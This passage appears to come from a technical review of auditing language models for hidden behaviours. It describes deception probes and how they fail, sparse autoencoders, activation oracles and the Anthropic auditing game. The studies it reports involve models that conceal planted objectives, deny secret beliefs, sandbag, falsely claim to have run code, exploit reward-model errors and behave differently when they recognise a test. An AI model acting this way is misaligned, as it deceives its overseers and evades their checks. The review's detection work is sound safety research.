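| Training in political values created negative associations | The same test on checkpoints from before and after that training |
| Web text mentioning these groups contains worse code or more hostility | Counts in the pretraining corpus, and a test of the base model |
| Training to refuse also disrupts replies that the model doesn't refuse | Checkpoints from before and after the refusal training |
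| Any unusual detail distracts the model | Equally rare but uncontroversial details, such as a bakery in Bhutan |
| The judge rates code differently when it contains political words | Ratings of the same code with those words removed |
| The developer intended it | The post-training data and reward code |

Analysts could use output tests alone to check the explanations that involve unusual details or the judge. The other causes would all produce the same pattern in the finished model's replies, so separating them requires earlier checkpoints or training data. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training an existing Llama model on R1's answers, often showed even stronger effects. This suggests at least part of the problem can pass from one model to another through the answers.

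### Fine-tuning as a test

A prompt test can reveal a behaviour only if one of its prompts triggers it. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. Analysts who have the weights can also train the model briefly on examples of a suspected behaviour and measure how readily the model adopts it.

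Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, developed a version of this test. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Kane and colleagues restrict training further by updating only a random fraction of the adapter's numbers, usually for 100 steps. They then divide the model's score for the behaviour after this restricted training by its score after unrestricted training. If the model scores 80 out of 100 after unrestricted training and 51 after training 5% of the numbers, the result is 0.64.

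If training can change very little in a model, a model that already has a behaviour should learn to show it sooner than one that doesn't. The restriction matters because almost any model will learn the behaviour from enough examples if training can change everything.

To test this, the researchers trained five pairs of small models. When the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies, one model in each pair misbehaved, for example by leaving out an obvious danger or completing only part of a task. The other behaved well under the same prompt. Ten prompting techniques, including fictional roles and supplying the opening of the reply, brought out the misbehaviour at indistinguishable rates in both models. But when the researchers fine-tuned 5% of each model's weights on 450 open examples of the misbehaviour, the model that already had it showed more of it than the other in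 all five pairs.

This case favours the test, because each well-behaved model had learned to do the opposite under the same prompts and might have resisted the new training for that reason. A more realistic experiment used seven models that other researchers had fine-tuned from Qwen3-14B, with the original as the control. The training examples were related to the planted behaviour but did not demonstrate it. For a model sceptical of certain AI laws, for example, they were in favour of releasing powerful AI quickly. The test still separated all seven models from the original, most clearly when it trained 10–20% of the adapter. However, Kane and colleagues had chosen models that already showed their planted behaviour clearly compared with the original.

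They also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma3-27b-it sometimes expresses distress after several turns of conversation. It learned to do so openly with 15–25% of the adapter, while two models without this tendency fell well short of their unrestricted scores. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run, which other researchers had found by searching through many prompts. With 5% of the adapter, it scored 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

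Analysts need to suspect a behaviour before they can collect examples of it, and the method doesn't reveal which situations trigger it. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the test raises false alarms or misses something, so a team that gets a positive result can't yet calculate how much to trust it.

### Revealed or taught?

If a model misbehaves after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have revealed an existing tendency or created a new one. Analysts can often answer the same question about knowledge by comparing what the fine-tuning examples contained with what the model can do afterwards. If a model fails a biology test, then passes it after training on 50 examples about something else, the knowledge of biology must already have been in the weights.

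This reasoning works less well for tendencies, because they take little information to describe. "Agree with the user" is four words long, and a few dozen examples may be enough to teach it. Analysts therefore need controls, such as giving the same examples to a similar model that lacks the behaviour, or giving the model under study examples of other behaviours.

Each control leaves other explanations possible. Two models may learn at different speeds because of differences in training unrelated to the behaviour. Some behaviours are also harder than others for any model to learn. Qwen's developers presumably trained it not to insult users or recommend drugs, so it might learn a false claim about running code more easily even if it had never made one before. Repeating the comparison with a second model that doesn't make such claims would help rule this out. Kane and colleagues did compare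 Gemma with other models, which makes the Gemma result more convincing than the Qwen result.

In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) measure how a model's weights change during fine-tuning, without looking at its outputs. They argue that what a model has absorbed is separate from how it behaves. If a model has already absorbed something, an adapter should need only a small change to learn it, and that change should point in much the same direction as the existing weights.

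The researchers tested their method on image classifiers with a backdoor that made the model assign images containing a trigger to the wrong class. For each class, they trained an adapter to push the model towards that class, then measured how large the change was and how closely it aligned with the model's weights. The class with the smallest, best-aligned change was the backdoor's target in 86.7% of cases, compared with 80.0% for the best competing method. In these models, a fifth of the training images contained the trigger. When the researchers reduced this to 1%, their method found the target in only 42% of cases, even though it could name about three classes on average.

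In one of their control experiments, the signal disappeared in untrained networks, so it does reflect something the model has learned. In another, the change was about the same size for images from the training set as for new images of the same kind. The method therefore detects whether the content is familiar in general, but cannot show that a model trained on a particular image. It would also be hard to transfer to language models, because they have no list of behaviours to try that is comparable to a classifier's fixed list of classes.

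### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises when it is being tested, and it matters most if the model then behaves differently. The models that Kane and colleagues trained to misbehave without review, for example, had learned to change their behaviour in response to explicit statements in the system prompt. Other models may pick up less obvious cues, such as an artificial scenario or a question that resembles a known benchmark.

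In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and conversations from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The study shows that models could often recognise a test when asked to look for one, but not that they did so unasked or that it changed their behaviour.

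*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides more direct evidence. The models they studied sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a scenario was probably a test. The researchers varied how much of the reasoning contained such statements and found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware of a test. Both studies used models from 2025, so their figures don't show how often current models recognise a test.

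Evaluation awareness can make a clean result much weaker evidence about normal use. Suppose a model fails on 2% of prompts in normal use but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of test prompts. Its failure rate in the test is then 0.2%, and it has a 55% chance of passing 300 prompts without a failure. If it recognised none of them, the chance of passing would be 0.2%. The 1% bound from a clean result still holds, but only for prompts that look like tests.

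Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. If it treats an artificial scenario as fiction, it may play a villain it would not play for a real user. Analysts can test for effects in either direction by giving the same task with and without a sign that someone is watching. They can also check whether the model behaves differently in real conversations, used with the users' permission. Both approaches depend on guessing which cues the model detects. It may not mention them in its answer or written reasoning, so some researchers look in its activations for signs that it has recognized a test.

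## What can be read from the model's internal activations?

Activations are hard to read directly because one layer of a medium-sized language model produces about 4,000 unlabeled numbers per token. Analysts have several methods for describing activations in words, all of which depend on someone's interpretation, though at different stages.

### Building a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input or output from activations. Suppose analysts want one that detects deceptive answers:

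1. They collect answers with known labels, for example 1,000 deceptive ones ($y = 1$) and 1,000 honest ones ($y = 0$).
2. They run the model on each answer and record the activations $h$ at one layer, perhaps at the last token.
3. They look for a list of numbers $w$ and a constant $b$ that make the formula below give high values for deceptive answers and low values for honest ones.
4. They test the probe on answers that they did not use in training, including new kinds of answer.

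$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w \cdot h$ means multiplying each activation by its number in $w$ and adding up the results. If a layer had only two activations, with $h = (2, 1)$, $w = (1.5, -0.5)$ and $b = -1$, then $w \cdot h + b$ would be 1.5 and $p$ would be 0.82. Training changes only $w$ and $b$, not the language model.

The probe's accuracy on its own training data is weak evidence that it works. With 4,096 activations, a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 examples, even if the labels are random. Testing it on new answers of the same kind exposes this overfitting, but doesn't reveal shortcuts. If every deceptive answer in the training set followed an instruction to lie, the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction. Analysts would notice only when they tested it on lies that nobody had asked for.

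### What a high AUROC means

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the AUC used earlier for backdoor detectors. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of deceptive answers the probe catches against the share of honest answers it wrongly flags. Both shares rise as analysts lower the threshold for an alarm. The AUC also equals the share of pairs, each with one deceptive and one honest answer, in which the deceptive answer scores higher. If three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the deceptive answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78.

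As with backdoor detectors, most alarms can be false when deception is rare, even if the probe's AUC is high. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.98, the scores of honest and deceptive answers follow normal curves of equal width, and 1,000 of a million answers are deceptive.

| Honest answers wrongly flagged | Deceptive answers caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 718 | 9,990 | 7% |
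| 0.1% | 426 | 999 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 208 | 100 | 68% |

At the 1% threshold, 93% of the alarms are false. A stricter threshold makes the alarms more reliable, but the probe then misses most of the deception. Analysts who want to use a probe on real conversations therefore need to know how much deception it detects at a very low rate of false alarms.

### Is the information there, and does the model use it?

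The main objection to probes is that they show only that information is present in the activations, not whether the model uses it. A model that screens job applications has processed the applicant's name, so a probe could probably predict the applicant's gender from the model's activations. The model's decision might still depend entirely on qualifications.

If a probe is powerful enough, its success may not even show that the model worked out the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that such a probe can learn any task from the activations if they preserve the whole input. They therefore also train the probe on a control task that it can learn only by memorising. In the real task, the probe labelled each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag,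 so "cat" might always count as an adverb. The difference between the probe's accuracies on the two tasks is its selectivity.

On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. This larger probe could memorise almost anything, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the extra layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with hardly any loss of accuracy. Selectivity can also change which layer looks most informative. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but more selective.

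A control task has to test for the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's chain of reasoning will work when researchers insert them elsewhere. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, with an average AUC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

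*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control tasks always measure what they should. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations identify the word, and the word determines its random tag, so they contain information useful for the control task, contrary to the method's assumption.

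Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test this, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed removing it, in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They trained a linear classifier for a property, found the direction $u$ (with length 1) that it relied on, and deleted that part of every activation:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

"Amnesic Probing" trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict a property from the activations of the language model BERT, then deleted the directions the probe used. It repeated this with new probes until none did better than guessing, then let the model finish its computation. As a control, it deleted the same number of random directions. How well a probe could predict a property was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions suffered when that property was removed.

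Analysts can also change the activations and measure the effect on the output. For example, they could add a multiple of a "woman minus man" direction to the activations at "nurse" in "The nurse said that" and see whether the gap of 0.92 between the log-probabilities of "she" and "he" grows. If it does, and random directions of the same size have no such effect, the direction influences the output. Very large changes can produce activations that never occur in normal use, so the effects of small changes are more convincing evidence.

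### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built the best-known deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They had a model process the same factual statements twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to be dishonest. They trained the probe on activations from all but the last few tokens of each statement. To score a new answer, they averaged the probe's output over the answer's tokens. They set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers.

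The original work reported that this probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at that threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, retested the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score for each answer. After they corrected the error, the probe caught 73.2%.

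Prompted lies may also differ from lies that a model learned in training. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests, includes both. Some of its models had learned to give wrong answers to yes/no questions when the prompt contained a certain kind of phrase. Others answered as if the user had a particular gender, but denied knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues report that the Goldowsky-Dill probe and a detector based on log-probabilities both performed close to chance in many of these settings.

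It is hard to know how much of this failure is due to the detectors. A model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say it without holding any belief about it. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of a contradictory belief in most of the earlier models they surveyed. They therefore trained 13 new models that mentioned their hidden belief in their written reasoning and denied it in their answers. They used indirect questions to check that the belief went beyond the training examples. For instance, a model that secretly believed the user was a woman should translate "I went" into French with the feminine form "allée". The better of their two base models used the trained gender in 78% of such cases.

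This table gives the median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
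| Log-probabilities of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still ranked trained lies above honest answers more often than not, but its threshold no longer worked. Its balanced accuracy was 0.52, which would mean it caught only 5% of the lies if it wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82. The comparison favoured the language model because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

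### What deception probes may be detecting instead

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes detect falsehood or something that usually accompanies it. The researchers had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and compared the answers with those of the normal assistant. A probe can tell the two sets of answers apart by recognising the character's system prompt, so in a harder version they placed both the true and the false answer after the same character prompt.

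In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's answer was either "(13)" or "[11]". These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0 means that the probe always ranked false answers as more truthful than true ones:

| Training data for the probe | Different system prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks the rule |
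|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill: instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill: characters with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney: "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Von Klinski: facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.141, much worse than guessing, so it was clearly responding to something. It had probably learned to detect disobedience, because a model trained to be honest usually breaks a rule when it lies. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this shortcut from their own training data by including true answers that disobeyed an instruction. Their perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, and the 0.976 under the same character prompt is better evidence. They expect probes to use other shortcuts that nobody has found yet. It is also debatable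 whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying, but they count it as a lie because it contradicts what the normal assistant says.

Writing style can mislead a probe too. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found AUCs of at least 0.998 on clean data for four Gemma 3 models, but performance collapsed when the style changed. Training on varied styles brought the average AUC back to about 0.98, even for styles the probe had not seen. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) attributes 70.6% of the variation in probe performance to the choice of instructions in the training data. It recommends choosing a probe for a specific kind of deception, which is difficult for analysts who don't yet know which kind to look for.

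### Larger probes and more data

More varied training data seems to help. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Half of the conversations contain a falsehood that is clear from the conversation itself. Their largest probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. They tested it on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another, so nobody could tell whether it was a lie from the text alone.

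The probe's AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. The researchers also tried a much simpler method, which was to ask each model whether it had responded truthfully and compare the log-probabilities of "No" and "Yes". This did just as well, with a median AUC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. Analysts should therefore try log-probabilities before they build a complicated probe.

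One model promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. When the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When the prompt described a free user, it caught only 2% of the false denials, so analysts who tested the model only as free users would have found almost nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the free setting the model may not "believe" it has the goal. This is plausible, but it makes the probe's failures hard to identify, because any lie it misses could be explained as a sincere statement.

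### Sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, analysts have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites the activations $h$ as a much longer list of features $f$, then tries to reconstruct the activations from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

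$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The list might have 65,000 entries for 4,096 activations, but the penalty keeps nearly all the entries at zero for any one token. The activations at "nurse" might then consist mainly of features 812, 20,317 and 41,006.

An SAE measures how active each numbered feature is. To find out what feature 20,317 means, a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate it most and suggests a name, such as "medical staff". If the feature is also active for "teacher" and "librarian", "jobs often held by women" might be a better name. Analysts can test a name by looking for texts where the feature should be active but isn't, or by changing the feature's activation and watching the model's output. The features also leave out the reconstruction error, which is the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

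In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent an SAE-based tool to look for hidden behaviours. The tool took the 50 most active features at each token of the audited model's responses to 50 general prompts. Another language model then discarded tokens whose features had no common theme, and the agent interpreted the rest. A real signal could be lost in the filtering or the interpretation, and the tool gave the agent little help.

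### Comparing the activations of two models

If analysts have a model from before and after fine-tuning, they can run both on the same text and subtract the activations. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the results at each position:

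$$\bar\delta_j = \operatorname{mean}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

The comparison of weights described earlier also requires both versions of the model, but here the analysts measure how fine-tuning changes the model's activations on particular text.

The average difference is a list of unlabelled numbers. To interpret it, Minder and colleagues fed it through the model's output layer, and separately inserted it into a short prompt, and recorded which tokens became likely. They also added the difference to the activations while the model answered ordinary questions. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, as in the owl experiment. Its likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist with the difference added, the model's response included "a cozy cat coffee".

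GPT-5 then used these results to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning, questioning both models to test its ideas. A second language model, which knew the right answer, graded the guess from 1 to 5. GPT-5 got a 5 for the cat model. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it guessed technical cooking instruction and got a 3, because it had identified the subject but not the false claims. Across 33 fine-tuned models, an agent given such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details. The second ratio is so high mostly because chatting alone rarely revealed any details.

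These models were unusually easy cases because each was fine-tuned on data about a single subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in unrelated text, most of the signal disappeared. A commercial model's post-training covers thousands of subjects, so the average difference may be much harder to interpret.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the analyst writes a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" after a few placeholder tokens. The software then adds the recorded activations $v$ to the oracle's own activations $h$ at those placeholders:

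$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned it on about a million examples, in which it had to describe a hidden system prompt, classify texts, or predict the words before or after the recorded activations.

The researchers tested oracles on models with secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task with encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The researchers wrote two versions of each question and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

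With an oracle, another neural network does the interpreting. The only measurement is $v$, and the oracle's description of it can be fluent but wrong, so someone has to verify it, for example by questioning the original model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also points out that the activations at one token contain information about nearby text, so an oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it. It might call a conversation deceptive because the words sound deceptive, without finding any sign of what the model was computing.

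The formula also divides $v$ by its length, so the oracle gets the direction of the activations but not their size. When analysts give the oracle the difference between two models' activations, a tiny difference and a huge one in the same direction produce the same input. The analysts therefore have to check the size themselves.

### Changing activations in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed models' activations as well as reading them. They asked models to decide whether to interview applicants, using real information technology CVs with names that suggested a Black or White, male or female applicant. As in the paired prompts of the previous section, the rest of the application stayed the same. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings.

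With short, simple prompts, the four open-weight models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in interview rates. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also asked the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always favouring Black over White applicants and female over male applicants. For Mistral Small 24B, information about Meta raised the racial gap from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models showed bias in the same direction when the researchers removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

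The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and it never mentioned either in its reasoning.

To find the race direction in a layer, Karvonen and Marks ran the model on a separate set of artificial decision scenarios. They subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. They found the gender direction in the same way. During the hiring test, they then moved every activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along each direction $u$:

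$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

If the groups average 4 and 2 along the race direction, $b$ is 3. An activation of 4.5 for one applicant and 1.8 for another both become 3, so the two no longer differ along that direction. The researchers made this change at every token and in every layer. Setting the value to zero instead severely damaged the Gemma 3 models, probably because zero can be far from any value that normally occurs.

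After the change, the gaps in interview rates were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. The cost to other abilities, measured on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, depended on the model:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
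| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

This is much stronger evidence that the models used information about race and gender than a probe could provide. General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the result, since most of their test scores and acceptance rates hardly changed. The method also worked when the CVs had no names but mentioned a college. Models favoured applicants affiliated with historically Black colleges, such as Howard University, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory, and using the race direction from the artificial scenarios removed most of this gap. A college can suggest things other than race, but race is the most likely reason for the gap because this particular direction worked.

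The experiment covered only two racial groups and two genders, and the applications lacked the detailed job descriptions that real recruiters use. Karvonen and Marks don't claim to have erased the models' knowledge of race and gender. An edited model could still associate nurses with women when it writes a story, so analysts would have to test that separately.

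## Do teams with fuller access find more?

Most of the results so far come from one research group applying one method. They rarely show how much a team gains from having the data and weights, because no team without them examined the same model. Researchers can measure the gain in an auditing game, where one group plants a defect in a model and teams with different access try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known game, which Anthropic ran in 2025.

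### A planted objective and four teams

The defect concerned reward models, the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, and continued its pretraining on documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to these documents, the study had found 52 errors that reward models make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and not to reveal its reasons.

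After this training, the model also exploited the five remaining errors, although no example or reward had taught it to. It could also pick up new ones from a prompt. When a prompt contained a news article about reward models favouring blocks of code, the model sometimes put a pointless code block into its answer to a question about a different article. Marks and colleagues concluded that it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever reward models supposedly rate highly, even if users would not want it.

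Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. They first looked for anything worrying. Later they had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace this habit to what the model had learned about reward-model errors and list more than 90% of those errors.

Three of the teams received the weights and a large sample of the training data: 4.5 million pretraining sequences, about 70,000 fine-tuning examples and about 10,000 reinforcement learning examples. Only 0.01% of the pretraining sequences, or about 450, came from the fictional documents. One of these teams agreed not to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as a list of features. The fourth team, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send prompts through an API. The table shows how long each team took to discover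 the documents, or how long it spent without discovering them.

| Team | Access | Route to the documents | Hours with anyone working | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single auditor | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| SAE team | Weights, data, SAEs | Odd behaviour in chats, then SAE features | 11 | 31 |
| Team without SAEs | Weights, data | Prompts, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
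| API team | Prompts only | Never found them | Over 14 | Over 70 |

The single auditor gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE features became active. After going through almost 200 features, the auditor reached one that was most active on texts about errors in reward models, which were the fictional documents.

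The SAE team took longer because it started from the model's behaviour. It noticed that the model would abruptly change the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and found a feature that was active at those moments. Similar features led the team to 44 fine-tuning examples in which the organisers had accidentally left a label for hidden reasoning. The team placed this label at the start of the model's replies and uncovered more odd habits. It then wrote a prompt listing these habits, and the eighth most active feature was about reward-model errors.

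The team without SAEs also wrote openings for the model's replies, such as "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention", and collected hundreds of continuations, some of which mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when it found the documents by luck. It had searched for Carlos Mendoza, a fictional person in one of the reinforcement-learning examples, and the language model that wrote the documents had used the same name. Marks and colleagues think the team would have succeeded anyway, because its next searches would have led straight to the documents.

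The API team came close to finding the common cause of the model's habits. When it asked the model to rate its own tendency to flatter from 1 to 10, the average answer was 8.5. But the team never found the cause, and it identified fewer than 15% of the habits.

### Was it the training data?

The most useful comparison is between the API team and the team without SAEs. The team without SAEs had the weights but in practice only sent prompts, so the main difference between what they used was the training data. This suggests that the data mattered more than the weights, although two teams are very little evidence. If one of the four teams was bound to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. The API team's members also came from outside Anthropic and may have known less about how the company trains its models.

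We can't conclude from the single auditor's 1.5 hours that SAEs are the fastest method. The organisers had planned only one SAE team. On the first day, a member in New York found the documents before most of the others, who were in California, had woken up, so the organisers made this person a separate team. The 1.5 hours are therefore the best time in a larger group, selected after the result was known.

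The documents would also have been easy to find without an SAE. Marks and colleagues later tried semantic search, which uses a small language model, not the audited model, to find texts similar in meaning to a query. When the query was the auditor's sentence, one of the fictional documents was the 20th result. SAEs worked better when the starting point was an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate. Semantic search usually failed on such examples, because a chocolate recipe doesn't resemble an article about reward models.

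Teams with the data still needed some idea of what to search for. A team reading sequences at random would have needed to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the planted ones. The successful teams got their clues by running the model and confirmed them in the data. The data could also have helped the API team rule out some explanations. For example, the team could not exclude the possibility that Anthropic had trained the model on each habit separately. The fine-tuning examples would have shown that this was unlikely.

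The biggest limitation is that the training data contained the secret in plain words. Real training data may contain no mention of the objective a model acquires from it, as with the number sequences that passed on a preference for owls. In that case, searching even the complete data would find nothing. The explicit documents also made the secret easier to uncover by questioning the model. When the researchers asked about the Oxford study by name, the model listed all 52 errors, so the API team could in principle have succeeded with the right question.

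In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model with public weights. Two prompting techniques that had worked on the original almost always failed on this model. Having the model write the user's messages as well as its own had revealed relevant information in 1.2% of the original's conversations, and having it continue a text about an AI assistant had done so in 11.4%. Writing the start of the model's replies also stopped working, so the team without SAEs might have found no clues in this version.

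An SAE trained on the original Llama model did contain a promising feature, which was active when the new model exploited an error and when it read the fictional documents. But in the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so an auditor could easily have misread it. No teams took part in the replication, so nobody has tested whether the feature would have helped them.

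### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

One model and four teams can't show which kinds of access help in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B and replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or withholding information from people who might harm animals. Of the four models with each behaviour, two learned it from example conversations and two from documents that described it. One model in each pair received stronger training not to confess than the other.

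The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool, or 896 runs per tool.

| Extra tool | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
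| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the agent's side has started, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Each of these three without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they use only the model's outputs. But writing the start of the model's reply or leaving out the chat format often requires the weights, so weights can be valuable even to a team that never looks at activations. The helper model mattered because the agent used the tools poorly on its own. In two thirds of the runs where the agent was able to make the model continue plain text, it never tried.

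White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped only on some models. With the milder training, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and stayed at about 34% for those that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Each baseline comes from 224 runs, so its margin of error could be as much as 6 points, and chance may explain part of these differences.

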